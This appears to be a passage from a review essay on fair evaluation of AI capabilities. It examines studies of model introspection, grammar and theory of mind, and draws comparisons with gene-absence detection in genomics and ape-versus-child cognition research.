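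Psychologists who compare groups of people describe what a fair test needs as *measurement invariance*. A test has it if two people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. For models, the condition is

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{model}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}).$$

A test that reports a capability as present or absent must have the same sensitivity and false positive rate for every model. Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee this. For example, if everyone takes the same mathematics exam in English, it is a worse test of mathematics for those who read English badly.

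A single set of scores can't show whether a test measures every model in the same way, because a low score may reflect low ability. Testing the same models with a different prompt gives more information. If two prompts rank the models in opposite orders, they can't both be fair tests of the same ability, and they may be testing different abilities. For example, a model could answer "yes" to the vague question about a "salient" concept because the concept was influencing it, without detecting that anyone had interfered.

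An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving every model the same set of prompts. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results, Qwen-32B reached 84% with its best prompt, Qwen-72B 96.6%, and Llama at least 75.2%, so none of the three looks incapable. Picking the best of 24 prompts after seeing the scores inflates all three figures. It would be fairer to choose each model's prompt using some concepts and measure its accuracy on others.

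### A required format and a habit of denial

Other models depend less on the wording. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Three prompts gave moderate detection rates without false positives in both models: Lindsey's original, one that let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and one that urged it to be sceptical. Both models did worse with two others, one that gave hints and one that never mentioned injection. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, describe the ability as behaviourally robust.

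But one of the seven prompts suppressed detection in Gemma and not in Qwen3-235B. It required a fixed format, with the line "Detection: Yes" or "Detection: No". An evaluator might choose such a format because it makes the answers easy to extract, and would then conclude that only Qwen3-235B has the ability. Macar and colleagues take the difference as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models. But with only two models, from different developers, something other than size could be the cause.

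Macar and colleagues also found a reason why models might answer the same question differently. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and earlier research had traced refusals to a single direction in the activations. They suspected that the same training teaches models to deny having any thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

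The original Gemma therefore said "no" to many injections that the altered version reported when given the same prompt. Training a single added vector raised detection even further, by about 75 points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, though such training could have revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

Base models, which have learnt to continue text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, behaved very differently. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect something on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at most of the injection strengths, but also on 42.3% of control trials, so it couldn't tell the two apart. Without the control trials, a reviewer looking at successful detections would rank it far above the finished Gemma, which had a rate of 10.8%, and under the any-success rule would wrongly give it credit almost at once.

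The base model's internal activity gives this null result some support. In the finished Gemma, Macar and colleagues found components that promote a default "no" and become less active when someone injects a concept. This pattern was much weaker in the base model. That is better evidence of a real difference than the models' answers alone, because a prompt written for an assistant may not suit a model that only continues text.

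### Detection that may be something else

Critics of this research argue that even its apparent successes may not show what they seem to. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into one sentence given to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They compared its raw scores (*logits*) for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. Injecting at the first layer with the greatest strength shifted the difference by 3.19 towards "YES", and the model's accuracy was 97.3% after they allowed for its initial preference for "NO".

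They then made the same injection and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The balance moved 3.22 towards "YES". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. The injection pushed the model towards "yes" regardless of the question, so the 97.3% gave no evidence of introspection. Even the strongest injection didn't move the average balance past zero, so the model would typically still have answered "NO". A reference pool that included the 97.3% without the control questions would list Llama-3.1-8B as having an ability it hadn't shown.

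The same model did much better on questions where a general push towards answering "yes" couldn't help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared for injections at later layers. An evaluator who asked only the yes-or-no question would have concluded that this model can't detect injections, even though its other answers show that it responds to them quite precisely.

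Lindsey's control questions make this objection less serious for Claude, but they don't remove it. A question with an obvious answer is a weak control if the evaluator measures only how often the model says "yes". In Qwen-32B, the helpful document allowed injection to raise the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 80. If the probability had started at one in 100,000, the same increase in the odds would have raised it to only about 0.08%, which an evaluator would barely notice. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on obvious questions, but up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Their better evidence is that the model could often pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of numbers, which a general shift towards "yes" can't explain.

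A model may also detect that something has happened without knowing what. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept on only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Of the 4,733 times it named a specific wrong concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly detected the content of the injection, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it.

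Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before Qwen began to reply. Qwen still detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones could take more than 40. This suggests that the model first reports that something is odd, and that the continuing injection then pushes it towards the right word.

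A study's definition of success can therefore determine which model seems to have the ability. Lindsey's 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 counts detection only when the model also gives the right name. Qwen's 53.9% counts detection alone and leaves out incoherent replies. Someone who put the two figures in one table would wrongly conclude that Qwen is more than twice as good as Opus 4.1 at the same task.

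Lederman and Mahowald's controls were also less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where this didn't happen, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than either at those settings, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that some of the effect is real. Qwen gave no false positives in 30 control trials, but the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is still 9.5%. That is small beside a detection rate of 53.9%, but could account for all of the 3.6% at the weakest layer.

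Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. A model that specifically detects changes to its activations should not report an injection on these trials.

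Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 48.5% of trials with the strange prompt but only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. It never reported one on ordinary control trials, so it passed by Lindsey's standard. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also mistook strange prompts for injections. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, none could reliably tell the first two apart.

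Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so the models may have access to their states but be confused about the cause. Singh and colleagues argue that success on Lindsey's test isn't enough to show that the models can introspect, at least if introspection means representing one's own states and not merely reacting to them. They don't claim to have shown that the models can't. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim that the models can represent their own states in this stronger sense, so a reviewer who enters their result and Lindsey's under "introspection" would credit the reference pool with more than either study found.

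Singh and colleagues' results also seem to show one model lacking a capability that the others have. Of the five models they tested, only Qwen2.5-72B didn't reproduce Lindsey's result with either of two prompts. With the prompt they used for their main results, it never reported an injection on control or injection trials. Qwen-3-32B reproduced the result with a prompt written as an instruction but not with one written as a conversation, so it too would have seemed to lack the capability if they had tried only the conversation.

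Yet Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment with the helpful document. The studies also differed in their methods. Singh and colleagues injected at a single layer while the model read the question, and judged the answer it gave. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected across 28 layers during earlier text and measured the probability of "yes". But within the latter set-up, adding the document raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, so the prompt probably accounts for part of the disagreement. To find out how much, someone would have to run each study's prompts with the other's method of injection. Until then, the zero in Singh and colleagues' test isn't good evidence that Qwen2.5-72B lacks an ability the other four models have.

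## What goes wrong when the reference group is human?

When the reference group is human, an evaluator can't match the tests by copying a prompt. People in a psychology experiment usually get instructions, practice trials and a pair of keys to press, while a model may get only the beginning of a sentence. In three cases between 2020 and 2024, researchers disputed whether such differences had made language models appear to lack an ability that people have. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores aren't evidence about current ones. But the amount of help still matters for newer models, as it did for GPT-OSS in Mukherjee and colleagues' 2026 study.

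### Forty practice trials

An English verb agrees with its subject, even when another noun is closer. The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has two subjects and two verbs, with one pair (*man* and *holds*) nested inside the other (*keys* and *are*). Many linguists consider this kind of nesting, called recursion, a hallmark of human language.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Yair Lakretz and five co-authors tested Italian sentences of this kind on 61 students and on an LSTM, an older type of neural network. They gave the network the start of each sentence and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability. It usually chose the wrong form for the inner verb in long nested sentences when one subject was singular and the other plural. The students also found the inner verb harder,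 but they did better than chance.

Lakretz and his co-authors had predicted the network's failure from its internal workings. Only a few of its 1,300 units carried a noun's number (singular or plural) over a long distance. In 20 such networks, disabling two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy on plural subjects to chance. Once the outer subject occupied these units, the network could not reliably track the inner subject. This is better evidence of a real limit than the wrong answers alone.

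In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) then tested four sizes of GPT-2 in English. GPT-2 is a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. When three words such as "near the cabinet" came between them, all four models did worse than chance in one condition, where a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. The study tested no people, and the claim about humans in its title came from the Italian experiment. Unlike the earlier study, it also had no mechanism to explain the failure.

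The Italian students received help that none of the models got. Each student came for two sessions of about 45 minutes. Each session began with instructions and 40 practice trials, which covered every type of sentence but used different words from the test. The student then judged 270 sentences and saw "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...") after each one. When Lakretz and his co-authors considered whether the comparison was fair, they looked only at earlier exposure to language. They noted that the network's training text contained about 80 million tokens, more than a child hears in three years, and that long nested sentences are rare for people too.

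Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a larger Transformer, and put several example sentences before each question to stand in for the students' training. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. GPT-3 had failed the hardest condition without examples. This suggests that the improvement came from the examples and not just from using a larger model, though Chinchilla and GPT-3 differ in other ways too.

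Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after training, they seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. An average over the whole experiment can hide this. Suppose a student scores at chance (50%) on the first five difficult sentences and then gets 80% of the next 40 right. Her average is 77%. A model tested on each sentence separately is always making its first attempt.

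"Chance" also meant different things for the network and the students. The network chose between two verb forms, so guessing would give 50% errors. The students judged whole sentences, and the study counted an agreement error only when they missed a violation. Up to two-thirds of the sentences contained some violation. A student who couldn't detect agreement errors, but guessed "incorrect" two-thirds of the time, would miss only a third of the violations and appear to beat chance. The study reports errors on correct sentences separately, which helps reveal such a habit, but an evaluator who compared only the main error rates would overlook it.

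### Asking about grammar or measuring it

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, called davinci2 and davinci3, on 80 English sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena. Half the sentences were ungrammatical. For each sentence, they asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty people did much better on those sentences, though not significantly better on the grammatical ones, and their answers were more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't tell possible sentences from impossible ones.

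The people and the models answered the same question under different conditions. The people had to press C for correct or N for incorrect, while the models could reply freely. Each person saw only one phenomenon, with the same ten sentences repeated ten times in random order, which made it easy to compare good and bad examples. The models got all eight phenomena mixed together. People's accuracy improved as the sentences repeated, but the models' overall accuracy didn't.

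Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests more than grammar, since answering it also requires understanding what "grammatically correct" means. Psychologists call such extra requirements *task demands* and have long known that they can hide abilities in infants and other animals. Hu and colleagues paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and checked which of the two got a higher probability from davinci2 and davinci3. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. People also did poorly on those sentences, with only 47.1% accuracy in Dentella and colleagues' own data.

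A habit of answering "yes" can hide an ability, and Dentella and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much it hid. Davinci3 was right 55.6% of the time and said "yes" 89.1% of the time, so it must have said "yes" to about 94.7% of the grammatical sentences and 83.5% of the ungrammatical ones. Signal detection theory assumes that a respondent says "yes" whenever the evidence passes some threshold. It measures the ability to tell two kinds of sentence apart, whatever the threshold, as

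$$d' = z(0.947) - z(0.835) \approx 0.64,$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With a neutral threshold, this *d*′ would give 63% accuracy. It would give about 67% if the model had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. The bias therefore explains only part of the gap between 55.6% and a nearly perfect score. Matched pairs also cancel out the effects of length and rare words, which may explain some of the rest. Or the model's probabilities may reflect grammatical knowledge that it doesn't use when someone asks it about grammar.

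Hu and colleagues also gave the models the exact prompt that people had seen, including the instruction to answer C or N. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, even by Dentella and colleagues' marking. But davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, so they were worse than people at judging a sentence when asked, even with the same instructions. Both models still usually assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one.

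Hu and colleagues point out that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as ungrammatical. If many native speakers accept a sentence, it is hard to call a model's acceptance of it an error.

*Reply to Hu et al.* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objects that Hu and colleagues replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons between two, and added new sentences. Leivada and colleagues also objected, Millière reports, that nobody can measure an equivalent of a model's probabilities in people. They are right that this part of Hu and colleagues' work doesn't give people and models the same task. But people can choose between two sentences, and had already done so for BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English sentence pairs. According to Millière, people scored 88.6% and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. When both made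 a similar choice, even a model from 2019 was only about seven points behind people, which is a difference in degree and not the absence of an ability.

Some studies use other response formats. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) compared ChatGPT with both groups on 148 phenomena. ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them on a seven-point scale, and chose the better of two. Qiu and colleagues attribute their results partly to these tasks and partly to differences in how people and models process language. Millière also describes a study by Ambridge and Blything in which GPT-3 rated one type of sentence on a five-point scale, and its ratings correlated very highly with adults' ratings. A reviewer who used only the yes-or-no results for GPT-3 would get a much worse impression of its grammar.

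### Did Lisa know about the curtains?

Giving people and models the same question doesn't ensure a fair comparison if they respond differently to uncertainty. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with 1,907 people on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except one, which asked about *faux pas*, or social blunders. Llama 2 70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, beat people only on that test.

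In one of the stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill but typically replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349 responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only two said that the speaker had known.

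Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 couldn't work out what the speaker knew, it could think of several possibilities but not rank them, or it could identify the most likely answer but didn't commit to it. They then asked GPT-4 whether the speaker *more likely* knew or didn't know. It answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation. Like Claude 2.1 with the sentence about sandwiches, GPT-4 had the relevant information but tended not to use it.

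Strachan and colleagues recognised a weakness in this result. The correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could get full marks by assuming ignorance in every story. They wrote new versions of six stories, in which the speaker's words suggested knowledge, ignorance or neither, and gave them to the models and to 900 new participants. GPT-4 and people both changed their answers to fit the story. Llama 2 answered much the same whether the story implied knowledge or gave no clue, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, even when there wasn't one. Its lead over people probably came from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

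GPT-4 was still reluctant to choose with the new wording. When the story gave no clue, 42 of GPT-4's 90 answers were that it couldn't tell, compared with 28 of 303 for people. When the story implied that the speaker knew, GPT-4 still declined to choose in 17 of 90 answers, and people never did. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training to avoid made-up claims may be responsible. They treat this caution as a real difference from people, who usually want to resolve social uncertainty, but not as a failure to infer what someone knows. The story doesn't include what Lisa knew, so GPT-4's first answer was also defensible as a literal reading.

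Practice within a session may help models too. On Strachan and colleagues' test of irony, GPT-3.5 made more errors on early questions than on later ones in the same chat. A model could therefore score lower if an evaluator asks each question in a new chat instead of asking them all in one.

### The missing human test

Sometimes researchers assume how the human reference group would perform instead of testing it. Webson and Pavlick found that models did almost as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They took this as a sign that the models didn't understand instructions as people do, because they assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading ones. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) later tested this assumption on people recruited online, in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* The underlying task was to say whether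 one sentence follows from another. Each participant answered one test question, with no practice or feedback, followed by four control questions.

People largely ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task. When the text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections (word endings that mark grammar), people scored 79%, and the four models scored between 67% and 83%. The models' success with such prompts is therefore not evidence that they differ from people.

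Testing people removed one supposed difference between them and the models, but it confirmed that the two respond differently to misleading instructions. Webson and colleagues chose sentences for which following the instruction would give the opposite answer from doing the underlying task. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored zero on the underlying task. GPT-4 and the older T0++ did the underlying task every time with this prompt. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 followed the instruction more often than the other models did, though its results varied a lot.

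Strachan and colleagues found a similar gap in the research on false beliefs. Models often fail when someone makes a small change to a standard story, such as putting the hidden object in a transparent container. Earlier researchers had assumed that people could handle such changes, but a sample of 757 people failed on half of them.

Evaluators also choose which people to include. Dentella and colleagues removed 14 participants who failed attention checks, and Webson and colleagues removed 93 who finished too quickly. These exclusions are sensible, but they make the human pool more attentive than people in general. Models sometimes get similar treatment. For example, Strachan and colleagues regenerated Llama 2's answers when it only repeated the question. If an evaluator discards careless answers from people but counts equally useless answers from a model as failures, part of the gap between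 their scores will come from that choice.

### Does needing more help count as a difference?

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the defence that the models they tested hadn't understood the task. They argued that if a model's defenders can blame the test for every failure, nobody can disprove the claim that the model has human-like abilities. A related objection is that people need less help, so a model that succeeds only with examples or special wording still differs from people.

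The disputes don't all support the idea that people need less help:

| Ability | What people received | What models received at first | What changed in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sentences | Instructions, practice and feedback | The start of a sentence | Example sentences came first |
| Judging grammar | A choice of two keys and one phenomenon | An open question and eight phenomena | The same two-way choice, or a comparison of probabilities |
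| Recognising faux pas | A question about what the speaker knew | The same question | The question asked what was more likely |

The objection is stronger for faux pas than for nested sentences. People had received far more help than the models on nested sentences, but on faux pas they answered the plain question as expected and GPT-4 didn't. That default answer matters to anyone who wants GPT-4 to respond to social situations as a person would. But a difference in default behaviour is a difference in propensity, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't infer what Lisa knew.

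It is also hard to say what would count as equal help for a person and a model. An adult in a laboratory already knows what a test is. Webson and colleagues quote Lampinen's point that a model trained to continue all kinds of text may not expect to be tested, and might follow a question with a blank line or a joke. They reduced this problem by using only models trained to follow instructions. They also ran a small pilot that told students after each question whether their answer was right for the underlying task. One student, told to judge paraphrases, soon worked out the real task from this feedback. People, too, can behave quite differently after a few examples. Webson and colleagues conclude that tests with examples are probably the better guide to what a model can do, but that results without examples still matter.

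Examples might also teach the model an ability it didn't have before, but practice might do the same for people. This is a reason to test both groups with and without examples or practice, rather than giving practice only to people.

Some of the re-tests did count against the models, which weakens the worry that no failure ever could. Llama 2 lost its apparent lead when Strachan and colleagues changed the stories, and davinci2 and davinci3 still couldn't judge grammar when Hu and colleagues gave them the instructions written for humans.

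## Have other sciences measured how often unique absences are artefacts?

The disputes about grammar and faux pas are individual cases, so they don't show how often a claim that one group lacks an ability is wrong. Geneticists have tried to measure something similar, because a gene can seem to be missing from a species when a search fails to find it. Psychologists who compare apes with children have a similar problem, but they have mostly listed flaws in one another's studies and haven't measured an error rate.

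### Genes that change beyond recognition

Species with a common ancestor inherit versions of the same genes, and these versions become less similar over time. Geneticists look for a gene's relatives by comparing its sequence with the genes of other species. Some genes seem to have no relatives outside a small group of species, and researchers have often concluded that these genes are new. This pattern is the reverse of one AI model failing where many succeed, because only a few species have the gene and the rest seem to lack it. But both inferences take a null result to mean absence.

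Weisman, Murray and Eddy (2020), in *Many, but not all, lineage-specific genes can be explained by homology detection failure*, tested another explanation. The relatives might exist but have changed so much that BLASTP, the usual search program, no longer recognises them. Their null model supposes that nothing unusual happened to the gene: it existed in the common ancestor, survived in the other species and changed at a constant rate. If the program's similarity score is roughly a count of matching positions, and each position changes at rate *R*, the expected score at evolutionary distance *t* is

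$$S(t) = L e^{-Rt},$$

with variance *L*e^(−*Rt*)(1 − e^(−*Rt*)). *L* depends mainly on the gene's length. Weisman and colleagues estimated *L* and *R* for each gene from the close relatives that the program did find, and extrapolated to the nearest species in which it found none. This gives the probability that the program would detect a relative there if one existed, which is the search's sensitivity for that gene.

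Suppose that *L* is 200 and that the program needs a score of about 37 to report a match, as it did when searching all of a yeast's proteins. If *Rt* is 0.25, the expected score is 156, and the program will almost certainly find the relative. If the gene changes eight times faster, the expected score is 27, with a standard deviation of about 5. The chance of detection is then only 2%, so we would expect the search to fail whether or not the relative exists.

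Weisman and colleagues applied the null model to 155 genes that seemed to exist only in baker's yeast and its four closest relatives. For 55% of these genes, the program had less than a 5% chance of detecting a relative in the nearest outside species, and for 73% it had less than a 50% chance. For 1,278 genes that seemed to exist only in *Drosophila* fruit flies, the figures were 46% and 76%. In each of the six groups of species they studied, between 10% and 20% of the genes had at least a 95% chance of detection, so the model doesn't explain their absence well.

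A model that predicted a failure to detect relatives for every gene would also appear to explain most absences, so Weisman and colleagues tested theirs on genes already known to have relatives outside their group. Using only data from inside each group, the model predicted at least a 95% chance of detection for more than 97% of these genes. They couldn't apply it to 220 of the 375 genes that seemed unique to the yeasts, because the calculation requires at least two detected relatives.

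An absence that the null model can explain may still be real. Weisman and colleagues point out that new genes may be short and change quickly, so the program would miss any relatives they had. When the sensitivity is 5%, a failed search multiplies the odds that a relative exists by 0.95, which is almost no evidence.

They therefore tried a more sensitive search on the yeasts. Genes often keep the same neighbours, so they looked only at the matching place on the other species' chromosome. With one candidate instead of thousands, a chance match is less likely, and a score of 24 is enough. In the example above, this would raise the chance of detection from 2% to 74%. Among the genes whose absence the model could explain, 19 had a matching place to search, and 11 of them turned out to have a relative. (The paper gives 46%, which doesn't fit these counts.)

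The same search could check 20 of the genes the model couldn't explain, and it found relatives for 12 of them. One of the 12, Spo13, has relatives in four outside species, although the model had predicted an almost 100% chance that BLASTP would find one in the nearest outside species. The gene may have changed faster at some point than the model allows. The model's prediction of high sensitivity was an extrapolation, and it was wrong for these 12 genes. The samples are small, but they suggest that an absence the model can't explain may still be an artefact.

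Another group, Vakirlis and colleagues, estimated that failed detection accounts for only 20% to 45% of apparently unique genes. They measured how often relatives become unrecognisable among genes that keep the same neighbours, and assumed that the rate is similar for other genes. Weisman and colleagues found that genes with stable neighbours change more slowly, and when they restricted their own analysis to such genes, their estimate fell to about the same level. The genes that were easiest to check had therefore given too low an error rate for the rest.

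### One annotation method or several

Before BLASTP could compare lists of genes, someone had to decide which stretches of DNA were genes, a step geneticists call *annotation*. If one laboratory marks a stretch as a gene and another doesn't, two species can seem to differ even where their DNA is identical.

Weisman's group later compared genomes annotated by one method with genomes annotated by several. *Annotation matters* (Prieto-Baños, Nevers and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixing the methods inflated the number of genes that seemed unique to one group of species. Mixing methods might also inflate the number of genes that a species seems to have lost.

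Prieto-Baños and colleagues compared four sources of annotations for the same 20 animal genomes, using one source at a time. With the best source, 6% of the genes in the median genome had no detectable relative. The figure was 30% with Augustus, a program that they ran without supporting evidence such as data on which genes are active. Using the same method throughout therefore doesn't prevent false absences if the method is poor.

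*Relics of interspecific hybridization retained in the genome of a drought-adapted peanut cultivar* (2024) reports that 6,447 genes in one peanut variety, 11.7% of its total, belonged to families missing from the annotations of two other varieties. When the researchers searched the other varieties' DNA directly, they found nearly all of the sequences, with perfect or almost perfect matches.

Brůna, Sreedasyam and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and methodological considerations when interpreting gene presence–absence variation in pangenomes*, examined the problem on a larger scale, using 37 soybean and seven cotton genomes that several groups had annotated separately. When they compared the soybean genomes by gene content, the genomes clustered by the group that had annotated them. Nearly identical genomes of the same variety looked less alike when different groups had annotated them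 than genomes of different varieties did when one group had annotated them all.

They then annotated every genome again with a single method:

| | Cotton, original | Cotton, one method | Soybean, original | Soybean, one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gene families added by each genome, on average | 8,851 | 4,008 | 3,006 | 887 |
| Gene families found in only one genome | 28.4% | 19.1% | 36.1% | 24.6% |
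| Identical sequences marked as the same gene structure | 44.5% | 87.0% | 61.5% | 96.5% |
| Identical sequences with any gene marked there | 80.9% | 97.7% | 89.3% | 99.1% |

The original annotations inflated the number of new families per genome by a factor of 2.2 in cotton and 3.4 in soybean. Mixing methods wasn't the only cause, because new families also accumulated 6.3 and 2.1 times faster in the original annotations of two sets of soybeans that each came from one group.

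The new method came from the institute where some of the researchers work, and it isn't publicly available. A method that finds fewer differences also isn't necessarily more accurate. But Brůna and colleagues checked it independently by comparing the raw DNA, which didn't require deciding where the genes were. Differences in DNA didn't predict differences in gene content under the original annotations (*r* = −0.12), but predicted them well under the new ones (*r* = 0.86).

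The new method still produced some artefacts. When it marked a gene in one genome, it marked nothing at the identical sequence in another genome 2.3% of the time in cotton and 0.9% in soybean (last row of the table). An average pair of genomes had about 31,000 identical sequences to compare, so these rates would produce hundreds of false differences. In each case, either the absence is false or the sequence isn't a gene.

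Deutekom, Vosseberg and colleagues come closest to measuring a general rate of false absence in *Measuring the impact of gene prediction on gene loss estimates in Eukaryotes* (2019). In 209 species, they looked for protein components that the common ancestor of all plants, animals and fungi probably had. They compared each species' annotated proteins with a translation of its whole genome, which doesn't depend on a list of genes. On average, 4.61% of the components in a species were falsely absent. The rate varied considerably with the type of loss, so the average can't be used to correct any particular claim.

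### Apes and children

Psychologists can't search a genome to check whether an ape that fails a test really lacks the ability. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) checked whether the apes and children in nine studies differed in anything besides species. In each study, researchers had compared the two groups directly and concluded that only humans have a particular social ability, such as understanding what another individual means by pointing.

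| Condition | Apes | Children | Studies in which it differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | In cages | Not in cages | 9 of 9 |
| Relevant experience | Mostly little contact with human gestures | Daily contact since birth | 9 of 9 |
| Sampling | Whichever captive apes were available | Mostly recruits from advertisements | 9 of 9 |
| Procedure | Varied | Varied | 9 of 9 |
| Age | 3 to 37 years | 1 to 7 years | 8 of 9 |

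Leavens and colleagues chose the nine studies as representative examples, so we can't use the counts to estimate how common these problems are in the field. When the species were tested under different conditions, a study's conclusion may still be true, but we can't tell from the study whether species or something else caused the result.

In one case, a later study showed how much the distance to an object could matter. Van der Goot and colleagues placed toys less than 2 metres from one-year-olds and food 6 metres from apes. About half of the children pointed from where they were, while every ape first moved as close as it could. The researchers concluded that only humans assume the kind of shared understanding that makes pointing from a distance useful. Leavens and others later placed food about as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, and roughly half of the chimpanzees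 also signalled without moving closer.

Averaging hid an ability in another of the studies. Tomasello and others found that apes did worse than children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Leavens later found that two of those apes, an orangutan and a chimpanzee that had grown up among people, did about as well as the children. Their results can refute the claim that no ape can do the task, though two apes are too few to show what is typical of their species.

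Leavens and colleagues report that later work refuted eight of the nine claims and partly refuted the other. Some of the refuting studies are their own, but Warneken, who led one of the original studies, also helped write a refutation of it. In most cases, the later work showed apes doing what the original researchers said they didn't do. This refutes the claim that apes lack an ability, but they may still use it less often than children do.

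Researchers who defend a species difference don't accept that the comparisons are generally unsound. In *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, Tomasello and Call replied to similar criticisms that Boesch published in 2007. They argue that experiments control for most of the suspected differences in conditions, and that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. Captive apes may even have more, they say, especially if people raised them. This is a good answer to the worry that captivity makes apes look less able, but it also supports Leavens and colleagues' view that experience with people affects the results.

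Defenders also dispute what counts as the ability. Tomasello (2018) argues that infants point to establish joint attention, and that apes didn't seem to have this aim in the gestures he studied. Carpenter and Call hold that no report clearly shows an ape gesturing only to share interest in something. Leavens and colleagues call this a double standard, since a one-year-old can't state her motives either. They are right that the same evidence should count equally for both species, but if the claim is about the motive for pointing, showing that apes point doesn't refute it.

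Researchers can also test whether a suspected condition matters by changing it within a single species. In *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, Clark and Leavens (2019) had dogs choose a cup after a person pointed to it. The dogs were either inside a child's playpen or had no barrier. In the first study, the playpen did not affect the dogs' use of pointing, but more of them failed to choose any cup. In the second, which used different dogs in each condition, those in the playpen did no better than chance and were again more likely not to choose. The barrier may therefore have affected whether the dogs responded more than whether they understood. Counting every missing choice as an error would confuse the two, as happened when the parser counted GPT-OSS's unreadable answers as errors.

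The layout can matter too. *The performance of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) on two versions* (Clark and Leavens, 2021) found that dogs behind a barrier did better when the containers were directly in front of them. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that apes also did better when the containers were further apart or when the experimenter made eye contact while giving the cue.

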